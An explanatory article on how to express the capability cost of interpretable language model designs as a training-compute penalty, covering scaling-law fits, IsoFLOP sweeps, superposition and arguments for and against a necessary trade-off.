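# Measuring the capability cost of interpretable AI models in training compute

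## What an interpretable design is and what it might cost

An interpretable AI model is one whose internal workings people can follow well enough to explain why it produced a given output. Most language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are not interpretable. Their developers choose the data and the training procedure, but training sets the billions of numbers that determine what the model does, and nobody can read those numbers the way a programmer reads code. Some researchers therefore restrict a model's architecture or training to make the result easier to understand. The constrained model may be less capable than the baseline, which is the best unconstrained model that the same resources could have produced. This shortfall is the interpretability gap. One way to express it is as a compute penalty, which is how many times more training computation the constrained model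 needs to match the baseline's capability.

### Training, loss and compute

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It computes these probabilities with a network of neurons, small units that each add up their inputs and pass on a result. Numbers called weights set how strongly one neuron affects another. During training, a program feeds the model text, compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually followed, and adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more probable. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes this stage, called pretraining, as the source of a model's intelligence, which developers' other methods mostly harness.

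Loss measures how badly the model predicts. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30, and a probability of 1 gives 0. The model's loss is the average over many tokens, measured in nats per token. Some papers report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.4, roughly the uncertainty of guessing among seven equally likely tokens.

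Two losses are comparable only if both models predicted the same text, cut into tokens in the same way, since some kinds of text are much easier to predict than others. The text should also be new to the models. OpenAI did this when it published the losses of 13 of its models on a fixed set of its own code that it had held out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses these losses. Pachocki wants developers to adopt loss as a common measure.

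Loss does not capture everything a finished product can do, because developers train models further after pretraining. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that among openly released reasoning models whose base models have equal loss, scores on a composite index of benchmarks rose about half as fast as those of the best open models overall. This limitation matters less when a constrained model and its baseline could both receive the same later training, though they might not benefit equally.

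Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, counted in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation). A common rule of thumb for an ordinary network is six operations per weight per token: two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. A model with one billion weights that trains on 20 billion tokens uses about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Developers can use extra compute to train a larger model or to train on more text. Either lowers the loss, with diminishing returns.

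### Why neurons can be hard to read

The obvious way to understand a trained network would be to work out what each neuron responds to. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal image classifier in which one neuron would fire for the colour red, another for a left-facing curve and another for a dog's snout. Researchers call these properties of the input "features". In real networks, some neurons match a single feature, but others respond to several unrelated things. A leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap.

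In the smallest example that Elhage and colleagues give, a network must compress the values of five features into two numbers and then recover the original five. Each feature can be drawn as an arrow on a flat page, where only two arrows can be at right angles to each other. When all five features are usually present, the network learns to keep only the two most important, with their arrows at right angles, and drops the other three. When each feature is usually absent, the network can keep all five, with the arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

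The arrows now interfere with one another. Suppose each has length one and a single feature is active at strength one. The readings for the two neighbouring arrows, 72 degrees away, are 0.31 when they should be zero, and the readings for the two farther arrows are −0.81. The network then sets negative numbers to zero, which removes the −0.81s, and a small negative offset can cancel the 0.31s. Serious errors arise only when several features are active together, which seldom happens if the features are rare. The network therefore fits five features into two dimensions with some noise, and neither dimension has a meaning on its own. If large models gain much of their capacity this way, a design that prevents the overlap has to give up features or fit them in elsewhere.

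Researchers disagree about how often neurons in large models mix unrelated concepts. In October 2026 Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that the early evidence had been misread, and that most neurons that seem to mix unrelated things developed from a single idea. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself". Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive or negative activity, taken separately) in one open model have a single main job. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, also found that neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that Cammarata stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). Even if every neuron had a label, there would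 still be many to trace. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, found that larger models need more neurons for each token, though a smaller share of the neurons they have. The dispute matters for constrained designs because the more readable ordinary models already are, the less readability such a design can add.

### Explaining a finished model or building a readable one

Most interpretability research is post-hoc, meaning that it tries to explain a finished model. A common tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a second network that researchers train to rewrite the model's internal activity as a few active features at a time. The rewriting is approximate, so an explanation built on it describes something slightly different from the model. A probe tests whether a concept can be read from the model's activity, but this does not establish that the model uses the concept. Researchers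 get firmer evidence when they alter a component and watch the output change. But Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, that such experiments yield many small findings that are hard to assemble into an account of the whole model.

The alternative is to build interpretability into the model. Gao and colleagues count a method as built-in, or intrinsic, if the model computes its output using the readable parts, so that changing them changes the output. Built-in methods are meant to give more faithful explanations, meaning ones that better match what the model computes. But they restrict everything the model learns, which may make it less capable, whereas post-hoc analysis takes effort from researchers but leaves the model's capability unchanged.

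**Sparse weights.** In an ordinary network, each neuron connects to thousands of others. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with the vast majority of their weights forced to zero, which leaves each neuron with a few dozen connections at most. This makes it practical to look for a circuit, the part of the network that carries out one behaviour, such as closing a quotation in computer code with the same mark that opened it. Sparse networks run inefficiently on current hardware, which makes them more expensive.

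**Concept layers** require the model to express its prediction through a list of concepts that people can name. A model that judges film reviews might first score the acting, the plot and the pacing, and then add up their contributions to reach a verdict. The model loses any relevant information that the list leaves out. Some designs therefore add a side channel for unlabelled information, which recovers capability but lets part of the computation bypass the concepts.

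**Simplified layers.** Designers can also replace a network's usual operations with ones that have a plain mathematical meaning. The classic case, much older than language models, is the generalized additive model:

F(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

In a generalized additive model, each input has its own curve, which a person can plot and inspect, and the prediction is based on the sum of the curves' values. The basic form cannot represent how the effect of one input depends on another. The Backpack language model applies a similar idea to text. It gives each word several fixed "sense vectors" for different shades of meaning and predicts from a weighted sum of them. This makes its predictions easy to break down, but the model may fall short where meanings combine in ways that a sum cannot express.

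**Modular experts.** A mixture-of-experts model has many subnetworks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Developers mostly use this design because it saves computation, and they usually tune the router to spread tokens evenly among the experts, so an expert need not correspond to any recognisable subject. Some interpretable versions keep most activations inside each expert at zero. Others use hundreds of thousands of tiny experts, in the hope that each will handle one feature.

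The families overlap, and Gao and colleagues group the designs somewhat differently, under five principles. They also note that researchers have tested most of these designs only at small or moderate scale, so costs measured today may not hold for commercial-size models.

### The alignment tax

The worry that a safer system might be worse or more expensive predates these designs. AI safety researchers call the extra cost an alignment tax. *Alignment Tax*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, defines it as the cost of making sure a system is aligned (that it does what people intend), relative to building an unaligned alternative. The cost may be developer time, extra compute or lost performance. The tax can range from zero, where nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system, to total, where alignment removes everything that made the system useful. For the cases in between, alignment researcher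 Paul Christiano distinguishes between finding the will to pay the tax and doing research to lower it.

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike divides the tax of aligning a model into lost performance, development effort and delay before release. OpenAI saw the first kind in InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, which did worse than its predecessor on some tests of question answering and translation. Developers recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the later training. Alignment training sometimes raises scores instead, which makes the performance tax negative.

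An interpretable model can still be misaligned, and people might dislike what they find when they read it. But interpretability has the same kinds of costs as alignment, so Leike's account of when those costs matter applies here too. In a competitive market, even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive, because customers can switch to a rival. A model that does safety research inside a laboratory doesn't face that competition. If the computing for that research would normally cost 1% of the next AI system's development budget, a tax of 1,000% would raise the share to 11%, which a developer could plausibly afford. The same compute penalty could therefore make an interpretable model unviable as a product but tolerable as a research tool.

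### Why compute is the better unit

Researchers have usually measured lost performance in benchmark scores. For example, the constrained model might answer 68% of the questions correctly and the baseline 70%. That two-point gap is hard to interpret. A rise from 50% to 52% removes one error in 25, while a rise from 96% to 98% removes half the errors. Benchmarks also saturate, so two models of very different ability can both score close to 100%. Two points on a mathematics test are not equivalent to two points on a reading test. On a benchmark of 500 questions, two points are only ten answers, and chance alone might shift either score by about that much.

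Multiple-choice tests can also hide differences because they score only the model's top choice. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.30 and a wrong one 0.40. If further training raises the right option to 0.39 and leaves the wrong one at 0.40, the model has improved considerably but its score is unchanged. A further rise to 0.41 makes the answer correct. Loss falls with both improvements, and falls more for the larger one, so it is a better measure of small gaps. But a loss difference of 0.05 nats tells people little about whether to build the model.

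Leike's remedy is to measure how much extra compute would recover the lost performance. If the aligned model matches the unaligned one only when it writes two answers to every request and keeps the better one, it needs twice the compute per request, a tax of 100%. The compute penalty applies the same reasoning to training. If a constrained model needs three times the baseline's training compute to reach the same loss, the penalty is 3×. A developer can use that figure to estimate a budget and to compare quite different designs. The budget is only approximate because a chip may carry out one design's operations much less efficiently than another's, as it does with sparse weights.

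A measurement of the trade-off has to cover both how much capability the constrained model loses and how much understanding people gain. The compute penalty measures only the lost capability. Deleting connections from a network at random could make it worse, and so produce a penalty, without making it any easier to understand. Gains in understanding are harder to measure because the field has no accepted score for interpretability. Gao and colleagues note that researchers mostly rely on proxies such as sparsity, and that a sparse network can still contain neurons with several unrelated meanings.

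OpenAI's researchers measured interpretability by the size of the smallest circuit that can still perform a task, and plotted it against loss for models of different sizes and sparsities. The best models on such a plot form the capability–interpretability frontier, where improving one score means worsening the other. A design with a high compute penalty can still be on that frontier, as long as no model with a lower penalty is as easy to understand.

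## How to state the cost as extra training compute

As a formula, the compute penalty at a given loss L is:

M(L) = C_constrained(L) / C_baseline(L)

C_constrained(L) is the minimum training compute needed to reach loss L with the constrained design, and C_baseline(L) is the minimum with the baseline design. Both are minimums because a developer can waste compute on either design, for example by training an enormous model on very little text.

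A constrained model's effective compute is its actual compute divided by M. A constrained model that used 3 × 10²² FLOP with a penalty of M = 3 has an effective compute of 10²² FLOP, so it is as good as a baseline trained with a third of the compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) uses the term for the opposite case, in which better algorithms raise effective compute above actual compute.

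### The reverse of a compute-equivalent gain

Researchers first used this kind of ratio to measure improvements. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, wanted to compare techniques that make a finished model better, such as teaching it to use a calculator or having a second model pick the best of 100 answers. Because the techniques raised scores on different benchmarks, Davidson and colleagues converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain, in four steps:

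1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure the performance with the technique, again using training compute C.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to match the improved performance.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If a technique improves a model as much as five times the training compute would, its gain is 5. An interpretability constraint usually makes the model worse, so C′ is smaller than C and the gain is below 1. A gain of 1/3 is a compute penalty of 3×.

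*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) defines a "compute multiplier" as the standard design's compute divided by the new design's at equal loss, which is 1/M. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats the gain as a function of compute instead of a single number, because the same change to a model can be worth more at one scale than at another. The penalty should be stated as a function of compute for the same reason.

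### Measuring both designs with an IsoFLOP sweep

To calculate M, researchers need the lowest loss each design can reach at each compute budget. They usually find it with an IsoFLOP sweep, which Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues used to plan the Chinchilla model in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022).

The sweep starts by training models of several sizes with the same compute budget. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, for N weights and D tokens, so a larger model has to train on less text. With 10¹⁹ FLOP, a model with 100 million weights can train on about 17 billion tokens, while a model with one billion weights can train on only 1.7 billion. The best size lies between the smallest models, which do badly because they have too little capacity, and the largest, which do badly because they have seen too little text.

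Next, the researchers plot loss against the logarithm of model size and fit a parabola to the points. The lowest point of the parabola is their estimate of the best loss for that budget. They need the parabola because the best size is probably not one they trained.

They repeat this at several budgets, which gives one minimum for each, and fit a curve through the minima. It usually has the form

L(C) = E + A · C^(−γ)

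E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because text is never fully predictable. A sets how much loss there is above E, and the exponent γ sets how fast that excess shrinks as compute grows.

Finally, researchers repeat this process for the other design and plot both curves on one chart, with compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis. At any chosen loss, the horizontal distance between the curves is the compute penalty.

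Chu, Pai and Ma (2026), in *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning*, made this kind of estimate for a modular design named NESTOR. They compared it with two versions of the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. One was a mixture-of-experts model and the other was a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. At the largest scale they tested, they estimated that the mixture-of-experts model would need 1.22 times NESTOR's compute to match NESTOR's loss, and the dense model 4.1 times. NESTOR is designed for efficiency rather than interpretability, and its "penalty" against the mixture-of-experts model is about 0.82×, meaning it needs less compute to reach the same loss.

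The sweep in *ArchSpace* (2026), a protocol for comparing new architectures with a baseline, takes 20 to 30 training runs per design, with four to six model sizes at each of five compute budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) ran sweeps of nearly this size on interpretable models in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They trained two kinds of language model, each with and without a concept layer, at four budgets with four to six sizes per budget. They counted the concept layer's own arithmetic in the compute, as a fair comparison requires.

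The parabola is only an approximation, since the true curve is usually steeper on one side of the minimum than on the other. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, tested the method on noise-free data generated from Chinchilla's published formula. The estimate of the optimum was off by 0.3% when the model sizes ran from half to twice the optimum, and by 4.1% when they ran from a sixteenth to 16 times the optimum. The error can be larger in real sweeps. When they refitted the published results for Meta's Llama 3, they found that the parabola method overestimated the best amount of training text by about 60% at the full model's scale, which would waste 6.5% of the budget. That is a lot of money for a developer, but an error of 6.5% would hardly change a penalty of 3×, because the penalty depends on how low the minimum is, and near the bottom of the parabola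 a wrong model size changes the loss very little.

### How the penalty changes with scale

Suppose the baseline follows the curve

L = 1.8 + 1.2 · C^(−0.15)

with C in units of 10¹⁹ FLOP. Its loss is 3.0 nats at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 2.23 at 10²² and 1.95 at 10²⁵. The numbers are invented but realistic: *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) reports a floor of 1.76 and an exponent of one sixth for the Chinchilla experiments. A constraint could make this curve worse by changing the factor 1.2, the exponent 0.15 or the floor 1.8.

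Take the factor first, and let it rise by a tenth to 1.32. At equal loss the floors cancel, which leaves

1.32 · C_constrained^(−0.15) = 1.2 · C_baseline^(−0.15)

M = (1.32 / 1.2)^(1/0.15) ≈ 1.9

The result does not depend on C, so the penalty is 1.9× at every scale. Offsetting a 10% increase in reducible loss takes almost twice the compute because loss falls slowly as compute grows.

If the exponent is 0.14 instead, the constrained model improves a little less with each increase in compute. The same algebra gives M = C_baseline^(0.15/0.14 − 1), or about C_baseline^0.071. The two designs are equal at 10¹⁹ FLOP, but the penalty grows by a factor of about 1.6 with every thousandfold increase in the baseline's compute.

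A higher floor is the most serious change. With a floor of 1.85, the condition for equal loss is

C_constrained^(−0.15) = C_baseline^(−0.15) − 0.05/1.2

As the baseline's compute grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero, and the compute that the constrained model needs grows without limit. The right-hand side reaches zero when C_baseline is about 1.6 × 10⁹ (1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP). From that point on, the baseline's loss is at or below 1.85, which the constrained model cannot reach with any amount of compute.

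The table gives the penalty at three scales. The number in brackets is the loss gap, in nats, between the two designs when both use the compute in the column heading.

| Change in the constrained curve | Baseline at 10¹⁹ FLOP | Baseline at 10²² FLOP | Baseline at 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor 1.2 becomes 1.32 | 1.9× (0.12) | 1.9× (0.04) | 1.9× (0.015) |
| Exponent 0.15 becomes 0.14 | 1.0× (0.00) | 1.6× (0.03) | 2.7× (0.02) |
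| Floor 1.8 becomes 1.85 | 1.3× (0.05) | 2.3× (0.05) | 14.6× (0.05) |

The loss gap is a poor guide to the penalty. The gap shrinks to an eighth of its original size in the first row while the penalty stays the same, and it stays constant in the last row while the penalty grows elevenfold. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, a scale at which a small research group can run experiments, the design with the higher floor appears to have a smaller penalty than the one with the larger factor.

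A penalty therefore has to be stated with its scale, and the scale has to specify which model's compute it refers to, for example "2.3× at 10²² FLOP of baseline compute". Davidson and colleagues note that when a gain varies with scale, two reasonable definitions give different values. In the higher-floor case, a constrained model needs 14.6 times as much compute to match a baseline trained with 10²⁵ FLOP. But a constrained model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP has the same loss as a baseline trained with about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which makes the penalty 6.7×. Both figures are correct penalties "at 10²⁵ FLOP", but they apply at different losses, so stating the loss removes the ambiguity.

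Real designs differ in both the factor and the exponent. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older type of network. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach one level of loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower level. When they compared a modern transformer with one without four later improvements, the ratio hardly changed with scale. Chen and colleagues found that making a standard transformer deeper and narrower gave a constant saving of about 1.08×. But when they inserted an operation that rescales the signal between groups of layers and adds back an earlier signal, the saving rose from 1.12× at 10¹⁸ FLOP to 1.25× at 10²⁰. Most changes to an architecture seem to affect only the factor, but nobody can assume this of a new interpretable design without testing it at several scales.

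### Converting model size into compute

Some experiments report how much larger a constrained model has to be, rather than how much more compute it needs. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so the compute penalty is the ratio of the two models' parameter counts multiplied by the ratio of their training token counts.

If both models trained on the same text, training compute is proportional to size, so a model that has to be twice as large takes twice as much compute to train. Davidson and colleagues used this shortcut for a family of models that had all trained on one dataset. The largest had 2.7 billion weights and the smallest 125 million, so they estimated that the largest took 22 times as much compute to train.

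However, developers normally train a larger model on more text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best model size and the best amount of text grow in roughly equal proportion, so a model twice as large needs about twice as much text and four times as much compute. A model ten times as large needs about 100 times as much compute. This square relationship is approximate. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, the best size grows as compute to the power 0.51, so doubling the size takes 3.9 times as much compute. Under an earlier rule, which called for 5.5 times the size and 1.8 times the text for every tenfold increase in compute, doubling the size would take only about 2.6 times as much.

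Whether the constrained model needs the extra text depends on what the constraint does to it. If the constraint makes each weight half as useful but doesn't change how much the model learns from each token, then a model with twice the weights, trained on the same text, reaches the baseline's loss, and the penalty is 2×. If the constraint also halves how much the model learns from each token, the model needs twice the text as well, and the penalty is 4×. An experimenter who automatically doubles the text along with the size would report 4× in both cases. A full IsoFLOP sweep avoids this mistake because it finds the best balance of size and text for each design separately.

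The supply of text may also run out. According to *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), a limited stock of data raises the lowest loss a model can reach, and no amount of compute can undo that increase. A constrained design that needs more text than exists would then have a higher minimum loss than an unconstrained one, even if the two would reach the same minimum with unlimited text.

### What can spoil a measurement

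The definition assumes that both designs have been carefully tuned to perform at their best. Chen and colleagues reused a standard transformer's training settings, such as how far to adjust the weights at each step, for a modified transformer. This raised the loss of a small model by less than 0.01 nats, but across the range of scales it erased the modified design's advantage in the exponent. Training an interpretable model with the baseline's settings overstates the extra compute that interpretability requires, while tuning the baseline too little understates it.

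The choice of baseline can matter even more. Chu and colleagues' figures imply that a dense transformer needs about 3.4 times as much compute as a mixture-of-experts model to reach the same loss. An interpretable model that matched the dense transformer would have no penalty against it, but a penalty of about 3.4× against the mixture-of-experts model. Researchers also cannot measure the penalties of two constraints separately and multiply them to get the combined penalty. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the gains from individual improvements and predicted a total of 21.7×, but the improvements together gave only 7.9×.

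Both designs also have to train on the same data. Chen and colleagues trained a model that grows deeper partway through training, and it matched an estimated benchmark score for a version of OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 with roughly 20× less compute. When they compared the same design with a well-tuned standard transformer on the same data, the saving at equal loss was only 1.8×. They describe the 20× figure as indicative, because the training data were different and the GPT-3 score came from a separate evaluation. Similarly, an interpretable model trained on good modern data could match an old baseline and seem to have no penalty.

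Extrapolation is harder to avoid at commercial scale, because few groups can afford full sweeps there. Small errors in loss also produce large errors in estimated compute. On the worked example's baseline curve, an error of 0.01 nats changes the estimate by about 6% at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 17% at 10²² and more than 50% at 10²⁵.

The estimate also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. Madsen and colleagues used their small concept models to predict the loss of one with eight billion weights. Their prediction was off by 0.11 nats using a formula with a floor, and by 0.47 using a straight line on logarithmic axes, which has no floor. An error of 0.11 nats is good for a loss forecast, but at a similar scale on the worked example's curve it corresponds to a factor of about seven in compute. Madsen and colleagues' smallest models were also unrepresentative, since the concept layer made up about 89% of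 the weights in a model of 10 million and only 4% in the large one. Their fitted exponents therefore call for caution. Even well-known curves can be wrong. After trying to replicate Chinchilla's fitted formula, the research group Epoch AI concluded that many results based on it may need revision. As a useful check, Chen and colleagues trained one further model with eight times the compute of their largest fitted run, and its loss was 0.03 nats below the forecast.

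Finally, equal loss does not guarantee equal skill after later training. Kaplan points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss does not measure what models gain from reinforcement learning, the stage in which they learn to solve science problems and write code. In figures from Kaplan's article, reproduced in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have the same pretraining loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score. To reveal such a difference between an interpretable model and its baseline, an experiment would have to give both the same later training.

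Researchers could instead calculate the penalty at equal capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures progress this way, as the fall in the compute needed to reach a given estimated capability. The result may differ from the penalty at equal loss. Chen and colleagues found a compute ratio of 1.8× when they matched their two designs on loss, but between 2.5× and 3.5× when they matched them on benchmark scores. If extra training barely raises a benchmark score, however, even a modest difference in score converts into an enormous amount of compute. Davidson and colleagues' simplest formula gave one pair of techniques a compute gain of 1.2 million× on a set of mathematics problems, and they considered some of the formula's estimates implausible.

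### Costs that training compute leaves out

A developer trains a model once but pays to run it every time somebody uses it, and two models with the same training-compute penalty can cost different amounts to run. An ordinary network performs about two operations per weight for each token it processes. A constrained model with a 3× penalty therefore costs about three times as much per answer if it has three times as many weights, whereas it costs no more per answer if it was trained on three times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues' Chinchilla used the same training compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but had a quarter of the weights, and it was both more capable and considerably cheaper to run. Epoch AI notes that developers who expect heavy use generally prefer a model smaller than the compute-optimal one. A penalty measured between two compute-optimal models may therefore differ from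 the one such a developer would face.

Poor use of hardware can increase chip time as much as the extra arithmetic does. Suppose the baseline keeps its chips at 40% of their maximum speed and the constrained model manages only 10%. A penalty of 3× in arithmetic then becomes 12× in chip time, which the developer pays for. Sparse weights complicate the count further because ordinary chips carry out multiplications by zero like any others. Leaving out these multiplications can make the count far lower, so a figure such as the 100 to 1,000× quoted for models with mostly zero weights should come with a statement of whether it includes them. Other counting conventions have smaller effects. Chu and colleagues compared designs with nearly equal compute by their own count, but under a common shortcut that ignores part of the arithmetic, NESTOR would have used 4–8% more than its baselines. Measuring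 training time as well provides a check on such counts. Chen and colleagues found that their savings grew with scale by that measure too.

Some interpretable designs also need labelled data. Before Madsen and colleagues could train their concept models, they had to build a library of more than 33,000 concepts and train a separate model to mark where each one occurs. They then used that model to label over a trillion tokens. Their formula for training compute covers the concept layer but not this preparation. A developer could reuse the labels for many models, which would reduce the preparation needed per model, but a new language or specialist field might need new labels.

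A method can require a lot of human labour even when the compute is negligible. Davidson and colleagues give the example of a model that checks mathematical reasoning step by step. Training it took about 0.001% of the compute used to train the underlying language model, but people first had to judge 800,000 steps. At five seconds each, that is more than 1,100 hours of work.

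## Theoretical arguments for and against a necessary cost

The definition of the compute penalty doesn't fix its size, and even allows it to be below 1×. Several arguments bear on whether an interpretable model must take more compute to train, and most of them don't rest on experiments with language models.

### The best model in a smaller set

One argument for a necessary cost takes a single line of mathematics. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, treat interpretability as a restriction on which models a training procedure may choose. Let H be the set of all models under consideration and H_I the subset that people judge interpretable. Every model in H_I is also in H, so

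lowest error in H ≤ lowest error in H_I

This holds for any definition of interpretability, but it does not determine the size of the gap. If one of the best models is interpretable, the gap is zero. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) points out that a trade-off arises only when none of the accurate models is interpretable.

The inequality also concerns the best model in each set, whereas training has to find a good one from a limited number of examples. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore split a trained model's error into approximation error, which is the error of the best model in the set, and estimation error, which is the extra error from choosing the model that best fits an imperfect sample. Restricting the set can never lower the approximation error, but it often lowers the estimation error because a smaller set contains fewer models that fit the examples by luck.

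Suppose the best unrestricted model has an error rate of 5% and the best interpretable model has one of 8%. With 200 training examples, estimation error might add 10 percentage points to the unrestricted model's error rate and 3 to the interpretable model's, for totals of 15% and 11%. If estimation error falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples, as standard bounds suggest, 20,000 examples would reduce these additions to 1 point and 0.3 points, for totals of 6% and 8.3%. The interpretable model is more accurate below about 1,100 examples, and the unrestricted model is more accurate above that.

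Compute-optimal language models train on trillions of tokens but would still improve with more text, so their estimation error isn't negligible and they don't fit the data-rich case. They have billions of weights, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best amount of text grows along with the best model size. A constraint that helped a model learn more from each token could therefore lower its loss.

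The inequality is also limited to comparing models of the same size. When researchers calculate a compute penalty, they let the constrained model grow, and a constrained model with two billion weights does not belong to the set of unconstrained models with one billion. A penalty below 1× is therefore possible against a fixed baseline, such as the standard transformer. If the baseline is instead the best design of any kind, such a penalty would not last, because developers would adopt the interpretable design and it would become the baseline.

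Requiring interpretability can also increase computation even when it doesn't reduce accuracy. Dziugaite and colleagues give an example from learning theory, in which the true rule has the form "A or B or C" and each part is a list of conditions that must all hold. A person can read such a rule, but no efficient algorithm can reliably find one that fits the data unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. The task becomes feasible if the algorithm may return a much longer rule, made of many small conditions of the form "u or v or w". The longer rule is equally accurate but harder to read, and learning it takes more examples.

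### The capacity that overlap provides

A more specific argument starts from superposition, the overlapping storage of features. If overlap lets a network act like a larger one, a design that prevents overlap must be larger to do the same work. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) notes that superposition reduces the compute needed for training, and that building networks whose neurons each have one meaning may be impractical until developers have orders of magnitude more compute. Adding neurons might not eliminate superposition. Elhage and colleagues think even arbitrarily large models can keep a large fraction of their features in superposition, because so many features are worth having. For example, language models store information about people of quite modest fame, and presumably about more such people than they have neurons.

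*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves limits on how far overlap can reduce the number of neurons a network needs. For a broad class of tasks, a network with n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features, compared with n features when each neuron computes one. Ignoring constant factors, overlap could let a network of 1,000 neurons compute up to 145,000 features and a network of 10,000 neurons up to 11 million, so the potential saving in neurons grows from about 145-fold to about 1,100-fold.

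Training compute depends on weights, however, and the comparison looks different there. Adler and Shavit show that computing m features takes at least on the order of m log m weights, however much they overlap. Consider a layer that reads 100,000 inputs and computes 100,000 features, each of which is present when two particular inputs are both active. The lower bound is about 1.2 million weights. A layer with one neuron per feature and every possible connection has 10 billion, nearly 9,000 times as many. But each neuron needs only its two inputs, so all but 200,000 of those weights can be zero. (This doesn't break the bound, which counts zeros too, because the positions of the non-zero weights also carry information.)

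The capacity argument therefore implies an enormous penalty if the zeros count as computation, and perhaps none if hardware could skip them. It also assumes that ordinary networks rely heavily on overlap. If most neurons have one main function, as Cammarata argues, the penalty for forbidding overlap would be smaller.

### Gentle and strong pressure

Alignment researchers have also debated a less formal argument online. Its proponents say deep learning works well because training can settle on whatever internal concepts predict best, whether or not people use those concepts. They argue that gentle pressure towards a property such as sparsity leaves the network almost as tangled as before, while pressure strong enough to make the network readable removes the freedom that made it capable. As an example, they say that useful levels of sparsity make training 100 to 1,000 times less compute-efficient.

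Some of these researchers are also suspicious of any constrained model that matches its baseline. Training already pushes the baseline to make full use of its neurons, so if a constraint leaves the loss unchanged, the overlap among features may have moved elsewhere. Anthropic's researchers worried about this with an activation function (the rule that turns a neuron's input into its output) that they designed to discourage overlap. It made some features easier to study, but they suspected that many other essential features were harder to study than in an ordinary model.

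A researcher who worked on the sparse models replied that the figure of 100 to 1,000 was pessimistic, because the team had focused on getting the method to work at all and had made little effort to make it efficient. The researcher also argued that a readable model 100 times behind the frontier, or roughly one GPT generation, would still be very valuable for science.

The argument also assumes that the constraint fits the problem badly. A constraint that matched some real structure in language would steer training in a useful direction and make the model both more readable and more capable. But developers have strong commercial reasons to look for any design that needs less compute, so it would be surprising if they had overlooked one that saved a lot.

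Pressure on a model to be interpretable can vary continuously from gentle to strong. *The Price of Interpretability* (Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues, 2019) calculates the tradeoff with accuracy across this range for small models. It scores how hard a model is to interpret and finds the lowest prediction error at each score. The resulting curve is the price of interpretability, and it depends heavily on the choice of score.

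One of their examples predicts a child's age from height and weight, both rescaled to a common range. The most accurate formula is 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight, with a mean squared error of 0.25. It has only two terms, so somebody who measures interpretability by the number of terms gives up no accuracy by using it. Somebody who reads the formula one term at a time may prefer a different one, because the height term alone gives an error of 1.13, while the best formula based on height alone gives 0.42. Keeping that better height term and adding a weight term gives an error of 0.39. Interpretability therefore adds either zero or 0.14 to the error on the same data, depending on how it is measured. A compute penalty is ambiguous in the same way unless it is reported with an interpretability score.

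### Many models that are almost equally good

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes the main case against a necessary cost in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She calls the necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, particularly for structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with a row for each person and columns for age and income. One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate whether somebody will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, is equally accurate.

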